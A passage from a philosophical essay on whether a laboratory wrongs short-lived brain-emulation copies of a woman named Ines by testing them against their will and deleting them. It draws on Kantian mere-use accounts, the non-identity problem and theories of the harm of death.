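But the sedated patient wakes up. The drug stops her from forming memories, but everything else about her carries on from the state she was in during the procedure. If she was anxious at the end of it, she may still be anxious in the recovery room. People with severe amnesia can even get better at a task they don't remember practising. So the woman who goes home continues the life of the woman who sat the tests, whereas nothing continues the life of a deleted copy. Ines continues the life of the woman she and the copy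 both remember being, and she would be drinking the same cup of tea if the laboratory had never started a copy.

Near the end of her procedure, the patient can look forward to dinner because she will be there to eat it. The copy can't look forward to Ines's dinner in that way, because Ines has been at home all along and the copy does not turn into her when the laboratory deletes it. The party guest in Hanson's example is in the patient's position, and 999 of Hanson's thousand plumbers are in the copy's.

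A defender can improve the comparison by supposing that the drug returns every synapse to its condition before the procedure, so that nothing from those three hours survives, not even a mood. The woman who wakes is then related to the woman on the table much as a restarted copy is related to a deleted one. Someone who would take this drug without worry, and who thinks that only psychological continuity matters, has a good reason to think that deletion is harmless when a restart follows. Someone who cares about the survival of the same brain can still distinguish the cases, and resolving this disagreement would require agreement about personal identity.

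Even with the stronger drug, though, the person who was given it gets up afterwards and goes on with the day. When the laboratory deletes a hundred copies and restarts none of them, a hundred women who could have gone on do not. The woman they were copied from does go on, but she was never in danger.

### What deletion costs a copy

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death does not harm us, because it is absent while we exist, and once it comes, we no longer exist. Deletion takes a moment and the copy feels nothing, so on this account she loses nothing. By the same reasoning, Ines would lose nothing if the staff killed her painlessly in her sleep. The argument applies to everyone, not only to short-lived copies, so a laboratory that relied on it would have to explain why it used copies at all.

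Many philosophers prefer the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel defended in 1970. It holds that death is bad for someone because it takes away the good life she would otherwise have had. A deleted copy's loss therefore depends on how long and how well she would have gone on living, and it makes no direct difference that she is only three hours old.

It is hard to say how much a copy loses when she is deleted, but her loss should be measured against what she would have had if the laboratory had never arranged to end her. Suppose the laboratory deletes her at five o'clock, but another team has booked the machine for six and would have shut her down then. Compared only with the later shutdown, deletion at five seems to take only an hour from her. By that measure, a laboratory could make deletion almost harmless by ensuring that its copies had no future anyway. But the comparison ignores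 that the shutdown threatens her too. If a government plans to hang a man at six and shoots him at five, it takes far more from him than an hour, because it was going to take the rest of his life either way.

The copy might then have had decades, though she would have spent them as software, without Ines's house or family. If nobody could have afforded to run her for that long, or to store her until somebody could, she loses less by being deleted and has more reason to object to the decision to start her.

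Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), thinks the deprivation account gets some losses wrong. A newborn who dies loses more years than a woman who dies at forty, yet most people think death is worse for the woman. McMahan explains this with what he calls time-relative interests. How much reason I have now to care about a good in my future depends on how good it is and on how strongly I am linked to the person I will be when I enjoy it. Memories, intentions and character provide many of these links, and a newborn has hardly any.

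Let *v*(*t*) be the value of year *t* of the life that someone loses, and let *c*(*t*), a number between 0 and 1, be the strength of the links between her now and herself in that year. On the deprivation account, her loss is the sum of *v*(*t*) over all the lost years. On McMahan's account, it is in effect the sum of *c*(*t*) × *v*(*t*). To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose that a newborn has 80 good years ahead of her, that Ines and a copy each have 40, that every year is worth 1, and that *c* averages 0.1 for the newborn and 0.9 for an adult.

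| Account | Newborn, three hours old | Copy, three hours old | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epicurean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deprivation | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Time-relative interests | 8 | 36 | 36 |

McMahan's account cuts the newborn's loss by nine-tenths but the copy's by only a tenth, although both have existed for equally long. A copy has an adult mind from the start. She remembers Ines's childhood and has opinions about her own old age. We usually think of very young creatures as weakly attached to their futures, but that is because a mind normally takes years to develop. The laboratory's edit to working memory leaves her links to her future nearly intact, though an edit that destroyed most of her memories and plans would weaken them.

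A defender may object that the copy is also closely linked to Ines, who has almost everything in common with her and whose future is safe. But McMahan cares about links between a person and her own later life, which he thinks depend on the same brain continuing to work. If likeness were enough, a woman with a very similar twin would have less to lose by dying.

### A hundred nearly identical afternoons

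Even if each copy loses a great deal, perhaps a hundred such losses are not a hundred times as bad as one. *Replication Ethics* (Adrian Kent, 2019) asks a related question about creating lives. Alice is 21 and terminally ill, and researchers have just enough time to scan her brain. They can run the rest of her life as an emulation *N* times, or they can run *N* different people once each. The emulations have no contact with each other or the outside world, and all the runs of Alice are identical.

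If one good life has value *V*, then *N* different lives have value *NV*. Kent considers two reasons to doubt that *N* runs of Alice are worth as much. According to "replication inferiority", they are worth less than *N* different lives. According to "replication futility", they are worth no more than one. Kent finds it hard not to think that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. He also says he might be happy to get an extra year of life as an emulation, but would be mildly grateful at best if someone promised to run the same year again elsewhere.

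Ines's copies are not exactly alike, but Kent argues that if a second identical life adds no value, a second life in which one patch of colour briefly looks different can add very little. So if replication futility is true, a hundred nearly identical afternoons of memory tests might have little more value than one.

This does not help with deletion, because the copies have already had their afternoons, and deletion takes away whatever would have come next. Over forty years the hundred women would have found different work, made different friends and come to disagree about many things, so the futures they lose are not replicas of one another. Someone can also doubt that creating another life is worthwhile without thinking lightly of ending it. Parents who see no point in having a third child still think it just as wrong to kill a neighbour's third child.

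A more radical suggestion is that identical copies share a single experience of the afternoon, however many machines are running. Kent notes that this fits the view that consciousness depends only on how a system processes information. He adds that it is hard to say what counts as one system, since we could regard a single computer as several by mentally dividing each wire lengthwise.

Bostrom argues that two identical brains have two experiences. If they had only one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so we could not object to it on that ground. The universe also seems quite likely to be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain almost certainly already occurs somewhere. If identical brains shared their experiences, nothing we did could then cause any new pain or pleasure, and it would be pointless to try. Bostrom leaves open whether there would also be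 two persons.

Bostrom uses the divided wires to find the point at which one experience becomes two. In his example, a computer made of copper wire runs a mind. Drawing an imaginary plane along the middle of a wire changes nothing, because current can still cross it. If something blocked the upper half, current would flow around the blockage through the lower half. Sliding a thin sheet of insulation into every such plane stops the current from crossing, so each half of the computer could receive different inputs and work out its own response. Moving the halves to opposite ends of the room makes no further difference. Bostrom concludes that the second stream of experience begins when the insulation goes in.

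Ines's copies are separate by this test. The staff can ask each one a different question, and after two hours seven want to leave while the rest carry on. If the afternoon is frightening, it frightens up to a hundred women. Kent points out that one could accept this and still believe in replication futility, but that is much easier to believe about happiness than about suffering. Few of us would be indifferent between torturing Alice once and torturing her a billion times.

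### Harm and use

An usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a falling child may harm the spectator without using him. People can also be used without being harmed. In some American hospitals, medical students practised pelvic examinations on women anaesthetised for surgery who had not consented to the examinations. An examination took a few minutes, usually caused no injury and left no memory. Patients who found out were often outraged, and in 2024 the federal health department told hospitals to obtain informed consent. Other patients presumably never found out, but it would be strange to say that the hospitals wronged only those who did.

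So the comparison with sedation can count against the laboratory. Suppose the staff sedated Ines, made her do three hours of tests against her will and sent her home with no memory of them. They would have used her merely as a means, even though she would have lost very little.

The main accounts of mere use, whether based on consent, shared ends or duties, set no minimum time. When the laboratory keeps the reluctant copy at her tests for an hour after she has asked to stop, it merely uses her during that hour, whether she is deleted at five o'clock or lives to be ninety. But a year of forced testing would be a much more serious wrong than an hour, and that difference matters to anyone who thinks good results can justify some wrongs.

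The view that deletion is like forgetting helps the laboratory's defence more when the charge of using copies merely as means depends on deletion being killing. On Fahmy's account, the laboratory uses a willing copy merely as a means only because deleting her breaks a duty that no consent can remove. If deletion is no worse than amnesia, it breaks no such duty, and a willing copy may agree to it as patients agree to the amnesia that midazolam causes.

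But patients do have to agree. A doctor who erased three hours of a woman's memory against her wishes would wrong her, even if nothing important happened in them. The uninformed copy and the reluctant copy could therefore still object to being deleted, even if they were wrong to fear it as death. A copy who thinks of herself as one part of a larger Ines may be content to be deleted at five, but even if the laboratory's staff find Hanson convincing, they cannot impose that view on a copy who does not share it.

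### Whether three hours is long enough to have ends

Someone might argue that Kant's rule protects people because they have ends of their own, and that a short-lived copy of Ines does not exist long enough to have any. On this view, the copy spends all afternoon on the laboratory's project, and her hopes are really Ines's.

But a copy starts with all the plans Ines had this morning, such as mending the roof, visiting her brother in June or learning Portuguese. Ines will carry out some of these plans. If the copy wants the roof to stop leaking, Ines's repair will fulfill that wish even if the copy has been deleted. Ines's brother will also have no one to mourn. In these respects deletion is less bad than an ordinary death, and this may be the soundest part of the comparison with forgetting. However, the copy also wants to see her brother herself, and a visit from Ines will not satisfy that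 wish.

A defender can reply that these are Ines's plans, which the copy only seems to have. But most of anyone's plans come from an earlier time, and a person's plans remain her own even when she can no longer act on them. A man serving a life sentence can still long to see the sea, though his wish is hopeless. The copies also form new ends after they start. Seven came to want to leave, which Ines never wanted, and the laboratory defeated that end when it finished the test.

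One of Hanson's own examples depends on spurs being able to think for themselves. Suppose a president wants a citizen to support a war but can't reveal his reasons. He sends a copy of himself into a sealed "safe" with a copy of her. His copy explains the reasons, and hers answers yes or no to whether she is convinced. That single bit is all that leaves the safe. The citizen outside has good reason to trust the answer only if her copy, in the short time she existed, weighed the evidence and made up her own mind.

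## The view that a copy cannot complain of the use it was made for

Suppose the reluctant copy asks what right the laboratory has to treat her like this. The staff could answer that they started her only because they had an experiment to run, and that she would otherwise never have existed. Most of her three hours were pleasant enough, so she did better than if she had never lived. The staff conclude that they have not made her worse off and therefore have not wronged her.

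This view is the non-identity defence. Philosophers usually call it the non-identity problem, because the same reasoning excuses conduct that seems plainly wrong. In *Persons in Prospect*, J. David Velleman imagines people in the twenty-second century who walk to work and read by candlelight because we wasted energy. If we had turned down our thermostats and showered less often, different couples would have conceived children at different times, and other people would have been born instead. So these people apparently cannot complain that we should have saved energy for them.

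### The slave child

Gregory Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) describes a couple who sign a binding contract to conceive a child and hand him over at birth, as a slave, to a wealthy man who pays them $50,000. In Jean Kazez's retelling, *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010), they want the money for a yacht. The child's life is hard but worth living, and he doesn't wish he had never been born. If the couple had refused the contract and had a child anyway, that child would almost certainly have come from a different sperm and egg, so this boy would not have existed. The couple could offer him the same defence as the laboratory, but hardly anyone would accept it.

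Kavka explains this by extending Kant's rule. As Kant stated it, the rule protects persons, and before the boy exists there is no person for the couple to use. For the same reason, it is unclear whether starting a copy counts as using her. Kavka's revised imperative forbids treating either rational beings or their creation merely as a means. The couple treat the boy's creation merely as a means to $50,000, so they act wrongly even if they leave nobody worse off. The laboratory does much the same when it starts a copy solely for her answers. It cannot defend itself by saying that she gained from being started, because the revised imperative concerns only why it started her.

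This answer raises a difficulty, because many parents have children partly for instrumental reasons, such as wanting help on the farm or an heir to the throne. In 2000 an American couple had a son, Adam Nash, after doctors selected an embryo whose umbilical cord blood could treat his sister's inherited anaemia. Most such parents do not use the child merely as a means, since they also want the child for his or her own sake. People who defend conceiving donor siblings usually point out that the family will love them.

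Kavka's revised imperative condemns a king's decision to conceive a son solely to have an heir, even if the king becomes a devoted father and the prince has an enviable life. Kavka's defenders could say that the king acted wrongly without wronging his son. But then the laboratory could admit that it started its copies from a bad motive and still insist that none of them has a complaint.

Kazez, in the comments under her post, describes a case in which nobody uses the child. A couple are visiting a state where everyone born there becomes a slave at 18. They want a child for ordinary reasons, have no contraception with them, and conceive one there. If they waited until they were home, they would have a different child, who would be free. They still seem to do wrong, so Kavka's imperative cannot fully explain why it is wrong to create someone for a life of slavery. It does well on another of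 her tests, that a principle should not imply that enslaved Americans were wrong to have children, because they did not have them for sale.

### What the laboratory could have done instead

The defence is most persuasive when nobody could have given the person a better life. A couple who conceive a child with hereditary deafness might have been able to have a hearing child, but that would have been a different child. Nothing in the making of a copy, however, corresponds to the chance meeting of a sperm and an egg. The laboratory could have run the same scan on the same machine at the same minute, then skipped the test and kept the copy. It is hard to see why she would have been a different person.

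The same is true if the technicians edit the file before they start it, so that the copy never has a normal working memory to lose. An unedited run would still plausibly have been the same woman with a better memory. The staff therefore can't tell her that she could not have existed without the experiment. They can only say that they would not have paid to run her without it.

This matters even to philosophers who accept that the couple in Kavka's case do no wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, David Boonin thinks we are uncomfortable because we confuse such cases with ordinary ones, in which a poor life is usually a sign that somebody made it poorer. But he limits his conclusion to flaws the person could not exist without. David Heyd is more permissive, and some of his language suggests that creators cannot make a child worse off so long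 as they were free not to have him, even if they could have given the same child a better life.

The laboratory has to rely on Heyd's principle, because Boonin's does not cover its copies. But Heyd's principle would also excuse a couple who damaged an embryo's sight for a bet before implanting it, if they would otherwise have discarded it. Melinda Roberts holds instead that whether someone is worse off depends on what the agents could have done for her, not only on what they would have done. By her test, the laboratory makes its copies worse off if it could have stored them, even if it had no wish to.

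### Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

The defence also assumes that an act cannot wrong someone unless it makes her worse off. James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can wrong someone by violating his rights even if it does not make him worse off. In his example, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith an airline ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still violated his right to fair treatment. A copy may likewise have a right not to be tested against her will, and the laboratory can violate it even if she benefits from the experiment overall.

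Parfit replied that someone who does not regret an act can waive the right it violates. If we can see in advance that respecting a right would do its holder no good, we may treat her as having waived it, as surgeons do when an unconscious patient needs urgent heart surgery. Woodward's example does not quite answer this reply, because the agent had no idea that the plane would crash.

Parfit's reply covers very little of the copies' case, though. A copy would gain nothing from a right not to be started, since respecting it would leave her without a life, but she would benefit from a right to leave the test, because she already exists and wants to leave. The surgeon also presumes a waiver only because the patient cannot speak, whereas seven of the copies have said what they want. Velleman goes further and holds that children have a right to be born into good enough circumstances and do not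 waive it by being glad to be alive.

Rights of that kind may be too broad. If everyone has a right not to be born into slavery, an enslaved couple who have a child violate it, which seems a harsh verdict on them. One solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Hallie Liberto, is to ask whether the creators exploit the new person by treating him unfairly compared with people who already exist, as Kavka's couple do but the enslaved parents do not.

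The laboratory does this too. It would never have kept Ines in her chair for an hour after she asked to leave, or killed her to save on storage, but it allows itself to do both to women who differ from her mainly in that the laboratory created them.

Other philosophers keep the word "harm" but deny that harming someone must make her worse off. Seana Shiffrin imagines that a gold bar, dropped from the sky as a gift, hits you on the head. You may be far richer, but the gift has still harmed you. Shiffrin thinks we may injure people without their consent to save them from something worse, as when a rescuer breaks a man's arm while pulling him from a wreck. She doesn't think we may do so simply to make them better off. Starting a copy saves her from nothing, because she did not exist before and could not have been in danger. So the laboratory cannot justify her suffering by pointing to the good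 things in her life. The problem is that parents cannot justify their children's suffering this way either, and Shiffrin accepts that having children is never entirely innocent.

On Elizabeth Harman's account, an act harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state, such as pain, disability or death. The edited copies' poor memory is arguably a bad state too, and so is deletion if it is death. The laboratory can object that all parents create someone who will die. For this sort of reason, Parfit doubted that "harm" in such a broad sense has its usual moral importance. But parents do not normally choose the date of their child's death and then carry it out, so the laboratory cannot defend deletion by comparing itself to them.

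### Whether a good afternoon makes up for it

The laboratory could make sure that its copies' lives were worth living, perhaps by giving each copy an hour of intense pleasure before the test. Bradley and Saad give three answers to this suggestion in the case of Emma, an emulation whom an imaginary company alters and tests until she is useful.

One practical objection is that companies would be under pressure to economise on emulations, as farmers are on cows. Farmers could give every cow a happy life and a painless death, but many customers prefer cheaper meat, so most cows get neither. The objection rests on a prediction about how companies behave, however, and a generous laboratory could prove it wrong.

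A more serious answer is that benefits don't usually cancel wrongs, even when the same person receives both. Bradley and Saad quote an example of Schwitzgebel's. Suppose a colleague once got a large pay rise only because he supported it. He can't then steal $1,000 from her, or punch her in the nose, and justify it by saying that she is still better off for having known him. Even if he later compensated her with something she thought was worth the punch, he would still have wronged her.

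Finally, benefits to one person do not make up for wrongs to another. A thief who robs you and then gives a stranger a generous present has not made it up to you. A company that gave its later Emmas delightful lives would have done nothing for those it had already destroyed. Similarly, the wrong to the seven copies who wanted to leave is not made up for by the 93 who found the afternoon agreeable.

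People can also easily read too much into the phrase "a life worth living". Kazez imagines a parent who, when she skips her medicine, is sometimes wildly nasty and sometimes wildly fun, so that her children have slightly more joy than misery. Nobody would think this made it all right to skip the medicine. Her children already exist, and one of Kazez's readers objected that a child who owes his life to the bad moments may reasonably think them worth enduring. That is a fair point about being created, but a copy already exists when the staff decide whether to let her leave, so she is then in the same position as the children.

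Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, reject the idea that a being we create should be grateful and ask for no more. They argue that if artificial beings like us owed us their existence, that would not appreciably reduce our duties to them, and that we would probably owe them more than we owe human strangers. In an essay quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015), Schwitzgebel compares our relation to such beings to that of parents to their children. Your child needs food because you brought him into the world, whereas a stranger would have needed it whether or not you existed.

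Kant thought much the same about parents. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he says that they have brought a person into the world without his consent and on their own initiative, and so owe it to him to make him content with his condition as far as they can. He adds that they may not destroy him as if he were their property. In its defence, the laboratory starts from the same fact, that the creator made the person's existence possible, but concludes nearly the opposite.

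Causing someone to exist may not be enough to create such duties. A fertility doctor helps bring hundreds of children into existence and does not have to raise any of them. But she leaves each child with parents who will. The laboratory might also be free of most of its duties if it passed its copies to an institution willing to run them, but until then they have nobody else to depend on.

### Whether starting and deleting are one act

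The staff may object that the pay rise and the punch are separate acts toward the same colleague, whereas a copy's life and her deletion are parts of a single arrangement. They would say they gave her an afternoon, not forty years, so deleting her when it ends takes nothing from her, just as someone who lends you a car for the weekend takes nothing of yours by collecting it on Monday.

The comparison between a copy's life and a borrowed car fails because a borrower agrees to return the car before driving it away, whereas a copy cannot agree to terms before she exists. The laboratory would also have to own her life as the lender owns the car, and Kant denied that even parents own their child.

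The package also hides the fact that the laboratory makes two decisions. Let *b* be the value to a copy of her three hours and *L* the value of the life she could have after them. At two o'clock the staff decide whether to start her. If they don't, there is nobody to benefit. If they do, she gets *b* if they delete her afterwards and *b* + *L* if they keep her. The non-identity defence compares *b* with her never being started. By five o'clock, however, she has had *b* whatever happens next, so the staff are choosing between *b* and *b* + *L*. Deleting her then deprives her of *L*, and planning the deletion at two o'clock does not make that loss smaller.

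Kavka's couple differ from the laboratory because their contract is irrevocable. To match it, the laboratory would have to run its copies on a machine that erases them at five and that nobody can stop. The staff would then face only one decision, at two o'clock, and the defence would be at its strongest. Even so, somebody built the machine that way, and the laboratory could have used another. If every computer able to run an emulation burned out after three hours, starting a copy might be like conceiving a child who is certain to have a short but happy life. People would disagree about whether that is permissible, but nobody would accuse the laboratory of deleting the copy.

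An objector who has argued that deletion is part of the use because the laboratory planned it from the start, like the salvage firm that planned to leave its diver on the seabed, can't now say that starting the copy and deleting her are unrelated. But her objection doesn't depend on their being unrelated. The diver's wages and his abandonment belonged to a single plan, and the wages don't excuse the abandonment. If the laboratory plans the deletion, the copy can complain about the whole plan as well as about her deletion at five.

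### Embryos created for research

People have made the same Kantian charge against scientists who create human embryos to study them. Jens Reich, whom Bertha Alvarez Manninen quotes in *Are human embryos Kantian persons?*, writes that the Formula of Humanity prohibits producing an embryo solely for scientific or medical purposes. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine bans creating embryos for research in the countries that have ratified it, but lets them allow research on embryos left over from fertility treatment. Kavka's imperative could explain the distinction, since people created the leftover embryos in the hope of having a child.

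The non-identity defence, that the copy would not have existed without the research, is of little use in this debate. A research embryo would not have existed without the research either, but this will not reassure people who think the embryo is a person, and others do not need reassurance.

Manninen instead questions whether Kant's rule applies to embryos. She reads the rule as protecting the capacity to use reason to set one's own ends, so belonging to the human species is not enough to be covered by it.

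She then argues that it is very hard to show, on Kant's principles, that conception creates a person. Kant thought that reason depends on a kind of freedom that no scientific observation can detect, so a biologist who watches a sperm fuse with an egg cannot tell whether a person begins at that moment. Manninen claims only that those who invoke Kant on behalf of embryos have yet to show that embryos are persons.

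The laboratory cannot use this answer. A copy who considers whether to finish a test and decides to leave has set herself an end, so she has humanity in Kant's sense, and Kant was open to the possibility of persons who are not human. The second half of Manninen's argument does not help either. Starting a program is a physical event in which nobody can observe freedom, but so is a human birth. We take adults to be persons because they give reasons and answer for what they do, and the copies do both. Anyone who still doubts that the copies are persons is rejecting the assumption behind the whole question, and does not need a defence based on their having been created.

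### The conflict with inherited consent

The laboratory may want to combine this defence with the claim that Ines's consent covers her copies. The staff would tell the reluctant copy that she agreed to the experiment before the scan, and that she would never have existed without it. The first claim seems to require that the copy is Ines, and the second that she isn't, since Ines would have existed even if the laboratory had never opened. Whether both claims can be true of the copy depends on the theory of identity.

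| Theory | Did the copy agree before the scan? | Would she have existed without the experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| She is a new person | No | No |
| She is Ines | Yes | Yes |
| She is one instance of a type | The type did, but this instance did not | The type would, but this instance would not |
| She shares her early stages with Ines (Lewis) | Yes | Disputed |
| She is continuous with Ines but not identical to her (Parfit) | Not strictly, but she has the memory and the intention | No |

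The laboratory needs a "yes" in the middle column and a "no" in the last. The type theory gives both answers only if "she" refers first to the type that signed and then to the instance that would not have existed otherwise.

Lewis's account comes closer to supporting both defences. On his view the copy signed the form herself, because she shares her early stages with Ines. One could also say that she would not have existed without the experiment, because there would have been no series of stages that began with Ines's birth and ended with a deletion at five o'clock. Both defences would then succeed. But if the laboratory gave her the whole of her life by running the experiment, it also gave her Ines's childhood, and it can hardly take credit for that.

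Lewis also held that what would have happened to someone if things had gone differently depends on her counterpart, the person in that other course of events who resembles her closely enough in the relevant respects. If the laboratory had never run the experiment, one woman would have had every experience the copy had up to the day of the scan, and she would have gone home. If that woman is the copy's counterpart, the copy would have gone home too, and the experiment deprived her of the rest of her life. It is debatable which resemblances are relevant, but some philosophers use counterparts to argue that people in non-identity cases could have been better off.

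Parfit's view also allows a laboratory to make both claims consistently. Strictly speaking, the copy is a new person who owes her existence to the experiment, but her links with Ines might be enough to make the agreement hers. As a rough parallel, a state that breaks away from another would not exist without the break, but it may still take over some of the old state's treaties.

The difficulty is that the laboratory would be treating identity as unimportant when it decides what the copy has agreed to, but as decisive when it decides what she has gained. If psychological continuity is what matters, then most of what matters in her life existed before the experiment and would have continued in Ines without it. The staff gave that life a second continuation, which lasted an afternoon. This may be worth something to the copy, but much less than the gift of existence that the defence relies on.

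The laboratory could avoid contradicting itself by arguing that the copy is either Ines, who agreed, or a new person, who has no complaint about being started. But each argument then has to succeed on its own. If the reluctant copy is Ines, she withdrew her agreement at four o'clock. If she is a new person, Ines's agreement never bound her, and starting her at two does not entitle the staff to keep her at the test after she has asked to leave.

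## The view that "merely as a means" is the wrong test

A critic can agree that the reluctant copy has a complaint but think Kant's rule misdescribes it. Perhaps the laboratory wrongs her by ignoring her refusal or ending her life, and calling this "mere use" only expresses disapproval of the staff. Several philosophers think the phrase describes how one person regards another. If they are right, we cannot use it to decide whether an experiment is permissible.

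### Regarding someone as a tool

Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, compares two scientists who experiment on animals. One uses whatever methods give her the best data, however much pain they cause. The other uses only painless methods, though she knows they work less well. Both use their animals as means, but only the first treats them merely as means. She does so even when her experiment happens to be painless, because she would hurt the animals if that were slightly more convenient.

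Parfit later turned this into a rough definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. We use someone merely as a means if we use her and regard her as "a mere instrument or tool", ignoring her well-being and moral claims and being ready to do whatever suits our aims. Even a little regard for her is enough to fall outside this definition. In the 1930s, bandits stopped a boat carrying Parfit's mother along a Chinese river. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose whether to lose her engagement ring or her wedding ring. Parfit thinks they did not treat her merely as a means, even if they acted wrongly.

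The definition also covers people whose actions are not wrong. In Parfit's example, a gangster buys coffee from a man he regards much as he would a vending machine. He would rob the man if it were worth the trouble, but it isn't, so he pays. On Parfit's view, the gangster treats the coffee seller merely as a means. Parfit concludes that the gangster's attitude is wrong but paying for the coffee is not.

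Robert Audi defends a related account in *Means, Ends, and Persons* (2016). He distinguishes treating someone *merely* as a means from treating him *solely* as one. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of a passenger who thinks of his bus driver only as a way of getting to work, but who would want to help if the driver clutched his chest and gasped. The passenger treats the driver solely as a means, but not merely as one. On Audi's account, an agent uses someone merely as a means only if she acts from instrumental motives, has no other concern about what she is doing, and is disposed not to acquire any. A technician could therefore think only about memory scores all afternoon without using the copies merely as means, provided he would respond if one of them panicked.

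According to Metapsychology's *Means, Ends, and Persons*, Audi holds that merely instrumental conduct of this kind is prima facie wrong, so he separates attitudes from acts less sharply than Parfit does. *Motives, Manners, Reasons and Consequences* (Cullity 2025) explains that in a later book, Audi says our obligations concern what we do, while our motives determine how others should judge us. The manner in which we act matters both to whether we meet our obligations and to how others should judge us. So a technician who wakes a frightened copy by barking orders at her may be failing in an obligation to her, even if he then runs the right test.

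T. M. Scanlon separates the two kinds of judgment more sharply. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, illustrates Scanlon's distinction with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only because it will make good publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, whatever we think of him for his reasons. Grover, in *Moral Dimensions*, reports Scanlon's view that an agent's reasons rarely affect whether an act is permissible but do affect its meaning, and so how we should blame the agent. Scanlon, in *Intention and Permissibility*, thinks people overlook the difference because they use the same moral principles to decide what to do and to judge how someone decided.

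### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories each run the experiment on Ines's copies as before, override seven who are only bored, and delete all 100. No copy suffers in either laboratory. One, the indifferent laboratory, would have carried on even if the copies had been in agony. The other, the kind laboratory, watches for distress and would have stopped at once if it had found any, regardless of the effect on its data. Its staff also sincerely believe that deletion does not harm a copy.

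On Parfit's and Audi's accounts, only the indifferent laboratory merely uses its copies. The kind laboratory does not, because it would have sacrificed its data to spare a copy pain, even though it never had to. Parfit defends counting this untested concern with a case in which a faulty machine is about to kill you. You can save your life only by injuring a stranger, Blue, who would lose a finger. If Blue lost a second finger too, you would also be saved from total paralysis, but you think it would be wrong to injure him further, so you prepare to live paralysed. You are plainly not treating Blue as a mere tool. If the threat of paralysis then disappears before you act, you no longer have to give anything up for Blue's sake, but your attitude to him has not changed, so you are still not treating him as a mere tool.

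Nevertheless, each laboratory has kept seven people in a test they wanted to leave and deleted 100 people. If deletion kills, the kind laboratory has killed as many people as the indifferent one. The copies might prefer to deal with the kind staff, but that kindness doesn't give any of them more time or a say in whether they are deleted.

One response is that Parfit and Audi have not described what Kant meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that their accounts have trouble with Kant's own central example, a borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan. Suppose the borrower would not murder the lender's family for money, and would not have lied if the loss were likely to bankrupt the lender. He has some concern for the lender, so on these accounts he does not use the lender merely as a means, but Kant would say that he does. The kind laboratory resembles this borrower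 because it cares about one thing that might happen to its copies and disregards the rest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* reports a stronger principle that Parfit could apply to the borrower. It condemns treating people merely as means, and also coming close to doing so by giving too little weight to their well-being or moral claims. The kind laboratory probably comes close, because it gives great weight to a copy's comfort but none to her wish to leave. But the principle would also condemn the gangster when he pays for his coffee, since he treats the seller merely as a means. Parfit therefore restricts the principle to acts that are likely to harm the person.

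*Parfit's Mere Means Principles*, a 2013 post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, objects that this restriction does not solve the problem.

Suppose a woman agrees to a small injury because it will save her child from a much greater one, and an egoist inflicts it only for a reward. His act is right, but he harms her while treating her merely as a means, so the restricted principle wrongly condemns it. *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* proposes instead that an act is wrong if it is incompatible with fully appreciating a person's rational nature and her status as an end in herself. Both laboratories then get the same verdict, because the verdict depends on whether someone who fully appreciated the copies could have done what the staff did. But people who disagree about deletion will also disagree about what full appreciation requires, as the post more or less admits, so the principle cannot settle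 their dispute.

### Kleingeld's reply

Kleingeld agrees with Parfit that the gangster uses the coffee seller merely as a means. On her account, this is because he does not make his use of the seller conditional on the seller's consent as a matter of principle. She can also agree that paying for the coffee is permissible, as she says the fame-seeking rescuer's CPR is.

They disagree about the kind laboratory. Kleingeld discusses a slave master who lets his slaves rest during the hottest part of the day. He gives them something they want, but he still uses them merely as means, because whether they rest is solely up to him. Similarly, the kind laboratory's staff would respond to a copy's pain but not to her refusal alone, so both laboratories use all their copies merely as means. On this view, the comparison discredits the attitude-based accounts and leaves Kant's rule intact. Kindness is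 the wrong test because the rule requires an agent to treat others' consent as a limit when deciding how to use them.

A critic can answer that Kleingeld's rule also distinguishes between laboratories that behave identically, if one releases copies on principle and the other only to keep its data clean. Since she judges outward actions separately from the reasoning behind them, we still need to know which actions are permissible. Reviving a jogger accords with the duty to help people in need. No comparable duty favours deleting a copy, but the staff's bad reasoning is not enough to show that deletion is forbidden.

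Honest mistakes make the gap easier to see. In another of Kleingeld's examples, a tired woman at a music festival sits down in the dark on a man in a drunken coma, thinking he is a large bag. She does not use him as a means in Kant's sense, because in her own reasoning she is using a bag. If the staff of a third laboratory sincerely believe their copies are unconscious files, they do not use the copies merely as means either. They may be to blame for not checking, but the copies lose as much as they would if the staff knew they were conscious.

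Kleingeld's rule is more useful for planning an experiment than for judging it afterwards. If a copy will not agree, the rule requires the director to find other acceptable means, postpone the project or give it up. This directs her attention to the copy's refusal rather than the purity of her own motives, as Scanlon would want. Kleingeld and Scanlon would still disagree about how to judge her if she released the copy for a selfish reason.

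(Scanlon does allow motives to matter indirectly. A rich aunt may be generous to her nephew only because she believes he cares about her health, and he wrongs her if he exploits the mistake. If the indifferent laboratory's copies agree to stay because the staff pretend to care about them, its indifference matters in this way.)

### Whether stronger reasons can outweigh the wrong

Even if the laboratory uses its copies merely as means, it might have a justification that Kant, who allowed no exceptions, would not accept. On the pro tanto reading, there is always a moral reason against using someone merely as a means, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. Kleingeld reports that Kerstein favours a revision of this kind. Kleingeld herself takes Kant's prohibition to be absolute, but leaves the defence of its absoluteness for another occasion.

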